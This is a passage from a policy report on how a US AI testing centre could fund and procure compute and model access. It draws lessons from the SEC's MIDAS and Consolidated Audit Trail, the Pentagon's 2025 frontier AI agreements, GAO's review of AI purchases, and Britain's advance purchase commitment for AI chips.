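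The main objection to a legal duty is that it could damage a voluntary relationship that now gives CAISI more than a law might. A company that is legally required to share its models has reason to supply the minimum and to dispute what counts as a new model. Developers currently give CAISI unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which a poorly drafted law might fail to cover. A duty on companies also would not have helped in February, when the president told the agencies themselves to stop.

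Better contract terms would address that problem more directly. An agreement could keep testing separate from a company's other government business, so that a dispute over a military contract would not end the testing, and a presidential order could exempt testing from any ban. CAISI could also ask for a copy of each model on machines the developer does not control. The Defense Department already received Claude in roughly this way. According to the district court, Anthropic could not change a deployed model, shut it down, or see what the department asked it. An API connection lacks this protection because the developer can quickly cut it off.

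However, a copy only preserves access to a model that CAISI already has. The company could still withhold its next model, which would matter more within a few months. Developers may also object that storing valuable weights on more machines gives thieves more chances to steal them. And a president who wanted to end the testing could revoke the exemption.

CAISI could use several suppliers for everything except the models under test. It could rent chips from two cloud companies and use models from different developers to read its test records. FedScoop reported that when agencies dropped Claude, some replaced it with other providers' products. A contractor for the Food and Drug Administration also switched from Claude to a competing model. But switching takes time and money even when a substitute exists. Trade associations told the district court that companies had to rebuild products for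 government customers. A centre whose annual compute budget covers fewer than 30 GPUs would also lose bulk discounts if it split its orders, and its engineers would have to maintain two systems.

Congress could replace gifts with fees that AI developers must pay into the Treasury, and then appropriate money to CAISI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission works in much this way, and recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. No company could punish CAISI for an unfavorable report by withholding its share, since the payment would be compulsory and would not go directly to CAISI.

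The AI industry could afford to cover IFP's $84 million budget. Split equally among the five companies with CAISI agreements, it would come to $16.8 million each. OpenAI's pledge to the Genesis Mission would by itself cover the whole budget for more than two years.

Congress could, however, collect the fees and still give CAISI only $10 million. Paying the fees straight to CAISI would avoid this, but its budget would then depend on how well the industry did, and it might come to see the industry's growth as its own interest. Congress would also have to decide whom to charge. A fee based on revenue would fall mostly on the large American developers and bring in almost nothing from the Chinese makers of open-weight models, so American companies would pay for testing their Chinese rivals' models.

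## The US Securities and Exchange Commission: buying traders' technology, then making the industry build it

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, faced a version of the AI testers' problem years earlier, when the firms it oversaw had far better technology than it did. In July 2012 it chose two remedies. It rented software from a trading firm and had it running within six months. It also ordered the stock exchanges to build a much larger system at the industry's expense, which took them twelve years.

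### Five months to explain half an hour

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Brasher (2025), writing for a federal appeals court in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, quoted an estimate that the crash destroyed nearly $1 trillion of market value in minutes. The SEC and the futures regulator did not publish their full account until 30 September.

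Part of the difficulty was that nobody had a complete record. The public "tape" of trades showed the best price on each exchange but not the orders waiting at worse prices, which are the ones that matter in a crash because prices fall to those levels. To find out who had traded, SEC staff sent requests to brokers through a system descended from paper questionnaires called blue sheets. Some markets also kept audit trails, time-ordered records of orders and trades. Combining these sources was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

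### MIDAS: renting a trader's software

The SEC hired Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second. American Banker's *SEC to Monitor Stock Markets in Real Time* put the first-year award at $2.5 million. The resulting system became known as MIDAS, the Market Information Data Analytics System. FinTech Futures' *SEC hopes for Midas touch from HFT surveillance system* reported that, less than a year after the SEC announced its plans, the system had been live for six months.

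Exchanges already sold detailed feeds of their orders to professional traders, and Tradeworx had software that could read them. MIDAS collects about a billion records a day from the feeds of 13 exchanges, each time-stamped to the microsecond, according to the SEC's *MIDAS* (2024). The SEC's staff can use these records to rebuild the order book, the list of all displayed offers to buy or sell a share, as it stood at any moment. They can also analyze thousands of stocks over six months or a year, which may involve 100 billion records.

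SEC staff use MIDAS to reconstruct market events, examine small flash crashes and follow long-term trends. *Tradeworx Talks Market Structure* (Flanagan 2014) reports that before 2013 the SEC had never had data on every displayed order on the national exchanges. Later in 2013 the SEC opened a public website with some of the results, such as how long a typical quote lasts before someone cancels it.

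However, the exchange feeds are anonymous, which is a serious gap for a regulator that has to prosecute people. An analyst using MIDAS can see that somebody placed and cancelled ten thousand orders, but not who did it or whether the same trader was active on another exchange.

The purchase also drew attention because the SEC had picked a supplier under its jurisdiction, as WatersTechnology's *Regulators Take Aim at Market Malfeasance with Industry-Supplied Surveillance System* noted. The SEC might have gone easy on Tradeworx because it relied on the firm, and Tradeworx might have learned which stocks investigators were studying. It is unclear what safeguards the SEC wrote into the contract. The division of labour gave some protection, since Tradeworx supplied data and tools and the SEC's staff drew the conclusions. Anyone who bought the same exchange feeds could also have caught Tradeworx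 altering the data.

The SEC found it harder to change supplier. In June 2017 it announced that it would renew its contract with Tradeworx without a competition (the SEC's *Synopsis Intent to Sole Source Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS)* (2017)). Two years later Thesys Technologies, part of the same group as Tradeworx, sold the business unit that ran MIDAS to the data company MayStreet, and the SEC transferred the contract to MayStreet (Markets Media's *MayStreet to Provide Data for MIDAS* (2019)). The work moved from a trading group to a data company only because the group sold the unit.

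### The Consolidated Audit Trail: ordering the industry to build

The SEC proposed the second system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), twenty days after the flash crash. It was meant to track every order across all markets, from the customer's instruction to the final trade or cancellation, and to identify who was behind it. In 2010 the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, expected it to cost $4 billion to set up and $2 billion a year to run. The SEC then dropped the demand for real-time reporting and adopted the rule in July 2012 by three votes to two.

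The rule gave the job to the exchanges and FINRA, a non-profit that polices brokers under the SEC's supervision. They filed a joint plan in 2015, and the SEC approved it in November 2016. By then the SEC estimated that CAT would cost $37.5 million to $65 million to build and up to $55 million a year to operate. The exchanges and FINRA run CAT through a jointly owned company in which each has a vote. Brokers, who would supply much of the data and money, have only an advisory role.

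In 2017 the company chose Thesys to build the system. The exchanges were due to start reporting that November and large brokers a year later. Thesys missed the first deadline, and in 2019 the company replaced it with a subsidiary of FINRA. CAT's accounts for that year show a loss of $75.2 million on Thesys's work, enough to pay for MIDAS for 30 years at its first-year price. Thesys came from the group that had delivered MIDAS so quickly, so the problem was probably the task more than the supplier.

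In May 2020, the SEC decided that if the exchanges missed any of four milestones, they could recover less money from brokers. It took the SEC eight years to add this penalty. Brokers began reporting share orders in June 2020 and orders for options (rights to buy or sell a share at a fixed price) a month later. The exchanges declared CAT complete in July 2024.

### How far the cost overran

CAT's budget for 2025 was $248 million, more than four times the SEC's 2016 estimate of yearly costs. Much of the growth came from the volume of data. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but CAT took in 154 trillion in 2024. Quotes from options market makers, firms that constantly post and revise offers to buy and sell, made up 63% of everything in CAT in early 2024, according to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026). Cloud hosting accounts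 for about two-thirds to three-quarters of running costs.

The court and the SEC disagree about the size of the overrun. Brasher wrote that the industry had spent $518 million by the end of 2022, nearly eight times the top estimate for building CAT. That comparison is unfair because most of the money went on running the system. The SEC counted only the second builder's work and found that construction had cost $58.6 million in 2016 dollars, within the original range. It put the total for 2019 to 2023 at $566 million, 5% above the top of a five-year range it had published in 2016.

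The SEC's comparison is too generous because it uses a ceiling of $538.7 million. The estimates of $65 million for construction and $55 million a year for operation add up to only $340 million over five years. Even after adjusting for inflation, running costs peaked at $168 million in 2024, three times the annual estimate. CAT did become cheaper per record, since message traffic nearly tripled between 2021 and 2025 while running costs rose by 14%.

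Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, told the SEC that trading volume did not justify CAT's high costs. Costs had started to fall despite record trading once CAT's operators changed how they handled options quotes and old data. CAT's 2026 budget is $156 million. In March the SEC went further: it let the operators delete data older than three years and process records more slowly, and it approved a spending cap, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). The SEC could have made all of these choices at the start.

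### Who pays, and whose data

The 2016 plan said exchanges and brokers would share the cost but left the split for later. The exchanges lent CAT the money while they argued about the split, and the SEC approved a formula only in September 2023, on the fifth proposal. For each trade, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange (or FINRA) would each pay a third. But the exchanges and FINRA could pass their third on to brokers. The SEC calculated that brokers would bear 77% of the cost if FINRA alone did this, and all of it if every exchange did too.

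Two of the five commissioners, Mark Uyeda and Hester Peirce, dissented. They objected that the formula did not align the incentives of the exchanges, which control CAT's spending, with those of the brokers who would pay for it. Citadel Securities and a brokers' trade group, the American Securities Association, sued the SEC and won in July 2025. The court held that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass on their whole share of the costs, and had relied on its 2016 cost estimates even though it knew the actual figures.

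CAT stopped sending invoices that November. In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar formula that expires in two years, and the same two challengers sued again. Twelve members of Congress supported them in *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026). No ruling appears to be public. The current fee is a dollar per million shares, which is tiny for any single trade but adds up for a firm that handles billions of shares (Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Miami International Securities Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026)).

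The privacy dispute led the SEC to reduce the personal data in the system. CAT was originally meant to hold investors' social security numbers, dates of birth, names and addresses. Randall (2026) reported in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the head of the American Securities Association called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC waived the requirement to collect social security numbers in 2020 and Americans' names and addresses in 2025, and in January 2026 it let the operators delete what they had already collected.

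A thief would now get much less information from CAT, but investigators also get less. Fourteen years after the rule, they still have to ask brokers for names through the electronic successor to the blue sheets, one of the systems that had proved inadequate in the flash crash. The SEC made 5,109 such requests in 2024, up from 3,722 in 2014, and expects the number to rise.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over CAT. It would repeal the 2012 rule, own the system and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or its contractor. Nasdaq, Citadel and the brokers' association SIFMA had supported funding from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). SIFMA also suggested that FINRA's subsidiary could keep operating the system. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and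 the exchanges remain in charge until the SEC adopts a final rule.

The SEC may struggle to afford taking over CAT. In August its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency would examine whether it had the resources to do so (Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). If Congress approved the takeover without raising the SEC's budget, the agency would have to take the $156 million from its other work.

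### Renting and mandating compared

| | MIDAS | Consolidated Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the SEC's budget | $2.5 million in the first year | Exchanges and brokers pay to build and run it |
| Total cost | Modest, though later renewals may have cost more | $518 million by the end of 2022; $156 million budgeted for 2026 |
| Time from decision to use | Under six months | Eight years until brokers reported, twelve until completion |
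| Control | The SEC is the customer and can end the contract | The exchanges and FINRA vote on spending; the SEC approves changes to the plan |
| Coverage | Displayed orders and trades, without names | Every order from start to finish, with the broker but no longer the customer's name |

The first row overstates CAT's advantage for taxpayers. The SEC recovers its appropriation from the industry through a fee on share sales, so traders ultimately pay for MIDAS too. But the SEC has to justify MIDAS's price in its own budget, whereas it could add requirements to CAT without finding the money for them. The exchanges, in turn, could hope to pass the cost on to brokers.

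The SEC set up MIDAS quickly because almost everything in it already existed. The software was in commercial use and the data was on sale, so the SEC needed an agreement with only one company. No exchange or broker had to change its systems. For CAT, more than twenty exchanges, many of them competitors, had to agree on a design, and brokers across the country had to produce records in a new format. The SEC also had to consult the public on the rule, the plan and each funding formula, and opponents could challenge the results in court.

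But the SEC could not have rented what CAT provides. No company sold a record linking each order to the broker behind it across every market, because only the brokers and exchanges had the data and only the law could make them hand it over. A fairer criticism is that the SEC used its legal power to make the industry build a computer system, when it could have demanded the data and bought the system itself, which is roughly what its November proposal would do.

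### What carries over to AI testing

CAISI's search for a commercial host resembles the SEC's purchase of MIDAS, because CAISI is looking for a service that companies already sell. A regulator can rent such a service without waiting for a larger system to be built. The SEC had used MIDAS for seven years before brokers first reported to CAT. But MIDAS worked because exchanges sell their feeds to any customer who pays. Open-weight and publicly sold models are available on similar terms, but unreleased models are not.

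If Congress instead told AI developers to build a shared testing system, they would have the same reasons to quarrel as the exchanges, since each would want a say in the design and a smaller share of the bill. A law could prevent much of this by setting each developer's share in advance and having the regulator buy the system, with industry fees covering the cost.

CAT's budget also shows the risk of misjudging volume. Longer test tasks need far more tokens, so a testing body that bases its compute budget on the number of staff or tests could make a mistake much like the SEC's. CAT's operators saved money by choosing not to keep some data, and a testing body could do the same by storing full records of dangerous results and only a sample of the rest.

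The conflict of interest is worse in AI. The SEC could check Tradeworx's data against the exchanges' own feeds, but when CAISI tests a closed model through the developer's API, it has no second source to check against. Some of the largest cloud companies, including Microsoft and Google, also develop models, so a tester that rents their chips may be trusting a company it is testing to keep the test questions secret.

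Market data is much more standardised than AI testing. Every exchange records the price, quantity and time of each trade, but the SEC still has to specify how far brokers' clocks may drift, with a proposed limit of 50 milliseconds for most of them. AI test scores vary much more with the tester's set-up. The exchanges and the SEC took four years to get from the 2012 rule to an approved plan. At the pace Tarassenko described to the House of Lords, AI companies would release about twelve generations of leading models in that time.

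The SEC also had legal powers that CAISI lacks. Exchanges and brokers must keep records and produce them on request, and the exchanges already had a legal duty to police their members, so the SEC could give them a joint task. American AI developers have no comparable duty, although one proposal would create an AI body modelled on FINRA. Incident reports would suit a CAT-style mandate better than test results, because developers can report the date, the model and the harm in a common format without first having to agree with each other on how to run a test.

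## The Pentagon's frontier AI agreements: contracts outside the ordinary rules

The US Defense Department can buy technology through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. In June and July 2025 it signed four, each worth up to $200 million, with the leading AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Few civilian agencies are allowed to use such agreements, though they might suit a testing body that needs new models quickly. The public knows little about what the department received under the four agreements.

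### How an other transaction agreement works

In 1958 Congress allowed the new space agency, NASA, to enter into contracts, leases and "other transactions". It gave the Defense Department a similar power in 1989 and extended it to prototypes in 1993. The prototype power is now in section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code.

An ordinary federal contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which has standard clauses on matters such as accounting, audits and who owns the results. In an "other transaction" agreement, the two sides negotiate nearly all of these terms from scratch. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, explains that this freedom can attract companies that dislike the government's intellectual property rules, slow awards or special accounting systems. But officials then have to decide which protections to put back, and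 they may not get to see the company's costs unless they ask.

Some laws still apply to these agreements. The department can spend only what Congress has appropriated, fraud is still a crime, and officials must use competition as far as practicable. But a losing company usually cannot ask GAO to review the choice of winner, as it could with an ordinary contract. It can ask only whether the department was entitled to use this kind of agreement.

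Before signing a prototype agreement, the department must show that the project qualifies. A "prototype" can be a pilot project or a new military use for commercial software. Usually, the companies must pay at least a third of the cost unless a company that does little ordinary defence contracting plays a significant part. Such a company can be large. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the procurement record for OpenAI's agreement, lists OpenAI as both a large business and a "non-traditional" participant. Once the project qualifies, the department holds some form of competition, negotiates terms and pays for the prototype.

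The supplier's larger reward comes after the prototype. If the department chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the department can order full production without another competition. Suppose a testing body with this power paid three firms $500,000 each to build a system for running agents in sealed environments. It could then order $20 million worth of equipment and support from the firm with the best system. That prospect gives firms a reason to take a small prototype seriously. But the competition for the $500,000 contracts then also determines who can get the $20 million order, so a company that skipped it has no chance to bid later.

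GAO has ruled against such a production award at least once. In 2018 it upheld a protest by the software company Oracle against a smaller rival's award, which was originally worth up to $950 million. The rival, REAN Cloud, had not finished the prototype, and the prototype agreement had not provided for a follow-on award.

### Describing a problem instead of a product

The department often chooses suppliers for these agreements through a commercial solutions opening, in which it describes a problem and companies propose solutions in a few pages or slides. Officials invite the most promising companies to present their ideas, ask one or more for a full proposal, and then negotiate. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, began using the method in 2016 and has aimed to get from problem to agreement in 60 to 90 days. An opening can also end in an ordinary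 contract.

An opening could have helped NIST in its search for a company to host AI models. NIST's list of requirements combined token sales with machine rental. In an opening, it could have said only that CAISI needs to test each new open-weight model, including altered versions, within days of release. One company might have offered a hosting service, another rented machines with the software already installed, and a third a partnership that provided both. NIST might also have learned of an arrangement its staff had not considered.

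Choosing between these proposals is difficult. Officials can score ten bids for the same server on one scale, but they have to judge each of these proposals on its own merits. That takes more technical knowledge than checking bids against a specification, and it makes the decision harder for losing bidders to check.

### The agreements with the four developers

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and announced the other three agreements on 14 July. The announcement, CDAO (2025), says that the office used its own buying authority and that the awards show defence purchasing "can move at the speed of emerging technology".

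Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because the competition's opening date does not appear to be public. HigherGov's record describes OpenAI's agreement as competed, but lists the number of bidders as "not applicable". The fourth award notice, reposted in EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025), names the company as AIQ Phase LLC. This is presumably xAI's contracting company, since the other notices name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but anyone searching for xAI would miss the notice.

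The $200 million figure is a ceiling. According to its notices, the Department of War committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing and the same sum to each of the other companies. In total, it committed about $8 million out of a possible $800 million. That still equals 80% of the most that Congress allowed CAISI for 2026.

At the time, Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the deal, which was due to finish in about a year, with other big Pentagon technology contracts, which advertise huge sums but spread them over many years and guarantee only a small part. By the end of March 2026, according to HigherGov, the recorded value of OpenAI's agreement had risen by one dollar and its end date had moved to June 2027, making it look much like the others. OpenAI may have received more through amendments or contracts missing from the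 record. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* found that a little-known training contract with the military's cyberwarfare command had paid the company $3.5 million.

Much of what the developers delivered is secret. A freedom of information lawsuit by The Intercept, a news site, produced more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that included logistics, intelligence and combat. The department now runs tools based on these prototypes on its classified networks. All four agreements also provide for the company and the department to share data with each other.

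Ordinary staff had to wait longer for some of the models. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), more than fourteen months after OpenAI signed. It is unclear how much of the portal the 2025 agreements paid for, but an exemption from the purchasing rules does not shorten the security approval and engineering work that follow signing.

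### Changing the terms as the work went on

The department renegotiated the agreements as its plans grew. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, let the company place its engineers with military units to help staff use the system. It also added a section on "System Oversight", which the department redacted in full. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section.

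Three days later OpenAI announced another change. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the new wording rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased data, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The wording published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) is a little narrower because it bars only intentional or deliberate surveillance. Buyers can also amend ordinary contracts if the supplier agrees, so public pressure probably explains the speed of the change as much as the type of agreement does.

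One disputed clause matters to testers, who often want a model that refuses nothing. A version of the OpenAI agreement released to The Intercept included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI's spokesperson said that the department had proposed this wording and dropped it when the company objected (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). If so, even a customer offering up to $200 million could not get an unrestricted model just by asking. For far less money, CAISI has studied models with reduced or removed safeguards, perhaps because developers trust a tester to use them only for tests.

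The same episode exposed poor record-keeping. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later because the department needed more time to investigate. An official suggested there had been a mix-up between the released papers and the actual contract. A regulator that was unsure which version it had signed would be in serious trouble, since it might have to prove in court what access a company had promised.

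Members of Congress also have trouble finding out what the agreements contain. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual limits on the use of AI (Warren 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). Poulson notes that other transaction agreements do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending website. They do appear in a separate procurement database, which has become harder to search without an account.

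By then the department had added more suppliers. On 1 May, according to Warren, it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. OpenAI, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX) already had agreements from 2025, while Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia, Reflection and Amazon's cloud business were new. The department left out Anthropic because of their dispute over military uses of Claude. As of September, it expected to finish moving all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It is unclear whether the department formally ended Anthropic's 2025 agreement, or whether any of the other three 2025 agreements has led to a production award.

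The department may also have bought the models before testing them properly. DefenseScoop reported in 2025 that the AI office would not fully explain whether or how it had vetted them. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer quoted in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, said testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than these awards did. This objection applies less to a testing body, which buys access to a model to find out whether it is safe.

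### What GAO found in 13 AI purchases

GAO's review, published in April 2026, studied 13 AI purchases in depth: four each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. GAO also interviewed Commerce Department officials, mostly about NIST's government-wide work. The 13 cases involved 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, so the review covers the July 2025 agreements only briefly. GAO picked the cases for variety, so they can show what problems occur but not how common they are.

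Officials at all five agencies reported a shortage of experts. A VA team buying software to help decide veterans' claims struggled to write the criteria for choosing a supplier. At the cybersecurity agency CISA, a lack of data scientists and security specialists delayed work on a system that detects unusual network activity. An exemption from the FAR makes this shortage worse, because officials then have to draft terms that the FAR already provides.

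Data and intellectual property rights caused trouble long after contracts were signed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that assesses storm damage from aerial photographs, but it had not obtained the right to share the results with other federal agencies or the states. A testing body could make the same mistake with a contractor's test records and not be allowed to show them to a foreign partner such as AISI.

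Prices were hard to predict. The Army turned down one proposal for targeting software for its new infantry fighting vehicle that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Officials on another Army project said that buyers often budget for training a model and forget the cost of the computing it needs afterwards. GSA chose to pay by usage for USAi because it expected most employees to use the models only lightly. A testing body that runs long agent tasks would use them heavily, so it might do better with a flat fee, if any supplier would offer one.

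Officials also struggled to test what they bought. NIST staff told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist because the systems vary so much. The White House budget office advises agencies to test a product before signing a contract and throughout its use, with data that the supplier cannot see. GSA does some of this testing for USAi, partly to learn whether a new version of a model is worth its often much higher price.

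The remaining two difficulties are slow purchasing and the weak contracts that resulted when agencies hurried. Officials found ordinary purchasing too slow, and VA leaders said that an award under the FAR can take two years. Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find possible targets in images, started without clear written requirements so that it could move quickly. Its managers then found that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. FEMA met a deadline for another project by using an existing contract, but that contract did not let it require the supplier to test the product after the award.

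Maven's managers have since added performance measures to their contracts. They also gave several companies small contracts and tested their products before committing to a larger purchase. A civilian agency could do the same under the ordinary rules, though it would normally have to open the larger purchase to competition too.

GAO made four modest recommendations, asking each of the four agencies with cases in the study to require staff to record the lessons of AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and send them to a shared GSA library. All four agreed. VA had shown the need for this in January 2023, when it dropped an AI tool for suicide prevention without recording why, even though it had several similar projects. GAO thought it was too soon to say which way of buying works best.

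### Evidence that open competitions work

The best evidence for letting companies propose their own ideas comes from the Air Force's small-business research programme. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of competition that the Air Force ran side by side from 2018. Officials specified the technology they wanted in conventional competitions, while firms in open ones could suggest anything they thought the Air Force might need.

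Winners tend to be better firms than losers, so Howell and colleagues compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. If the cutoff is 70, a firm that scored 71 and a firm that scored 69 are probably about equally good, so any large difference in how they do later is likely to come from the award.

Compared with narrowly losing, narrowly winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital by roughly 5 percentage points, and its chance of winning a military contract outside the programme by roughly 7 points. Conventional awards had no such benefit. They mainly made a firm more likely to win further awards from the same programme, a form of dependence on research grants. Open competitions also drew younger firms with less government experience, but Howell and colleagues found signs that openness had benefits beyond attracting different applicants.

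These results apply only loosely to the agreements with AI developers. The Air Force made small awards, many of about $50,000, to small firms. An award of that size can change a start-up's prospects but would hardly affect Google's. The study also measured sales and investment, which are only indirect signs that the military got better technology. The results are more relevant to small companies that write AI tests or build testing software, and a testing body could reasonably hold an open competition for that work.

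Auditors have been more critical of other transaction agreements. GAO's 2026 review repeats its earlier finding that these agreements may be less accountable and transparent than ordinary contracts. In September 2025, GAO called for better contracting data so that the Defense Department could tell whether the agreements work. In 2021, the department's inspector general found that the department could not accurately track the projects it awarded through consortiums, large groups of companies that share one umbrella agreement. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* criticises the fast-tracking of military AI more broadly and argues for rules and oversight from purchase to use.

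The study and the audits are compatible, because an open competition can also be well documented. Howell and colleagues could measure the effects only because the Air Force had kept the scores of losing applicants as well as winners. Nobody could use public records to repeat their study on the July 2025 agreements, because those records do not even show who else applied.

### Whether a civilian AI body could buy this way

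An agency needs permission from Congress to sign other transaction agreements. Homeland Security's permission lapsed on 1 October 2024, and officials told GAO a year later that they were trying to get it back. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, can use these agreements for the semiconductor programmes under the CHIPS Act of 2022. But NIST does not appear to have a general power that would let CAISI rent computing or buy tests this way.

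CAISI might get some of the benefits through GSA, which has had a temporary power to run commercial solutions openings for fixed-price contracts of up to $25 million. That is more than four times what IFP's fully equipped centre would spend on compute in a year. GSA already works with CAISI on testing models for USAi, so it could plausibly run such a purchase for CAISI.

The ordinary rules have also become lighter. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to cut the FAR to provisions that are required by law or essential to sound purchasing. The council responsible for the FAR issued new text part by part, and most agencies were following it by April 2026, although formal rulemaking was still under way. The new text generally directs agencies to buy commercial products and services when they can, and to use government-wide contracts in certain cases. The administration also wants GSA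 to do more of the government's buying.

The rewrite should save time on purchases of services that companies already sell, such as model hosting. It could also leave CAISI with FEMA's problem, because a contract written for the whole government is unlikely to cover raw prompting or the deletion of test questions. The rewrite cannot change statutes, so losing bidders keep their right to protest to GAO, and NIST gains no power that only Congress can grant.

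Congress could add that power to one of the bills that would write the centre into law, though it is unclear whether any current bill would do so. The same question arises for any new regulator, such as the federal agency for licensing advanced AI systems proposed in a 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Such an agency would not inherit the Pentagon's buying powers, so its founding law would have to specify any exemption.

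A regulator would need tighter limits than the Pentagon. The department's agreements include confidential terms, data sharing and company engineers working alongside government staff. Those arrangements may suit a customer, but they are risky for an agency that may have to fine the same company. Congress could limit the power to purchases of computing, tests and testing software from firms that do not develop advanced models. It could also require the agency to publish the number of bidders and the main terms of each agreement, and cap production awards at a fixed multiple of the prototype's price. With a cap of ten times, the $500,000 prototype in the earlier example could lead to an order of up to $5 million, and the agency would have to hold a new competition for anything larger.

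## Britain's promise to buy AI chips in advance: commitments and prizes

Other transaction agreements help an agency buy technology that companies already have or can adapt quickly. But some of the technology a testing body wants does not exist yet, such as hardware that could run a company's largest model while hiding its weights from the tester. A company may not develop such technology if its main customers would be a few public bodies that might decide not to buy it. The British government has tried to solve this problem for AI chips with an advance market commitment, a promise to buy the chips once they are developed. It made the promise in November 2025 and named three suppliers in December 2026.

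### Why a supplier wants the promise first

A chip designer spends most of its money before it sells anything. A large customer can then bargain the price down to little more than the cost of making each chip, because the firm would rather sell at that price than not sell at all. A firm that expects this may never develop the chip. An advance market commitment fixes the price and quantity before the firm invests, so the buyer can't force the price down later.

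An advance market commitment pays only for a working product, whereas a research grant pays for the work even if it fails. The buyer therefore doesn't have to guess which design will succeed, but it must specify precisely, years ahead, what a product that doesn't yet exist has to do.

As an invented example, suppose a firm must spend £10 million to develop a server for secure testing. It has a 40% chance of success and, if it succeeds, would earn £50,000 per server after production costs. When the firm decides whether to start, each promised order is therefore worth 40% of £50,000, or £20,000. It needs 500 promised orders to expect to break even.

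A regulator that needs 30 of these servers cannot make such a promise alone. Its orders would be worth £600,000 to the firm, or 6% of the development cost. To cover the rest through a higher price, it would have to let the firm earn about £833,000 on each server. Seventeen agencies that each needed 30 servers could together promise 510 orders, but they would have to agree on one specification. If one agency dropped out, the remaining 480 orders would be too few.

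The agencies would also have to set aside the full price. If each server sells for £150,000, 500 of them would cost £75 million, which is more than AISI's annual budget of £66 million. The agencies would pay nothing if the firm failed, but they could not spend the money on anything else while they waited. CAISI would struggle to join at all, because a US agency generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated.

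The agencies must promise to buy more servers if suppliers compete. Suppose two such firms try, their chances are independent, and they split the orders if both succeed. A firm that succeeds would then receive 80% of the orders on average, so the agencies must promise to buy 625 servers, but the chance that at least one server works rises from 40% to 64%. Outside demand reduces the number the agencies must promise to buy. If a single firm expects banks and hospitals to buy 300 servers, the agencies need to promise only 200.

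### From £100 million to three contracts

The AI minister, Narayan, told a House of Lords committee that the government would commit up to £100 million to buy British start-ups' chips for public supercomputers (*New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, 2025). The companies would first have to pass due diligence and reach a performance benchmark. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* (2025) reported that ministers had modelled the promise on Britain's purchases of COVID vaccines. Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, conceded that £100 million "sounds small" next to American and Chinese spending.

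The comparison with COVID vaccines is a little misleading. In 2020 Britain paid vaccine makers part of the price up front and could not have recovered all of that money if the vaccines had failed. Under a pure advance market commitment, the vaccine makers would have carried that risk.

The government raised its advance purchase commitment to £150 million in June 2026. Ministers argued in the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) that using new chips in a real system proves that they work and attracts investment, and that many British firms would struggle to get past the prototype stage without a credible early customer. The money will buy inference chips for a new £750 million supercomputer for AIRR, the national resource that includes Isambard-AI. A further £250 million will buy other specialised chips later. The remaining £350 million is for hardware from established suppliers, the data centre and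 related infrastructure, according to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026).

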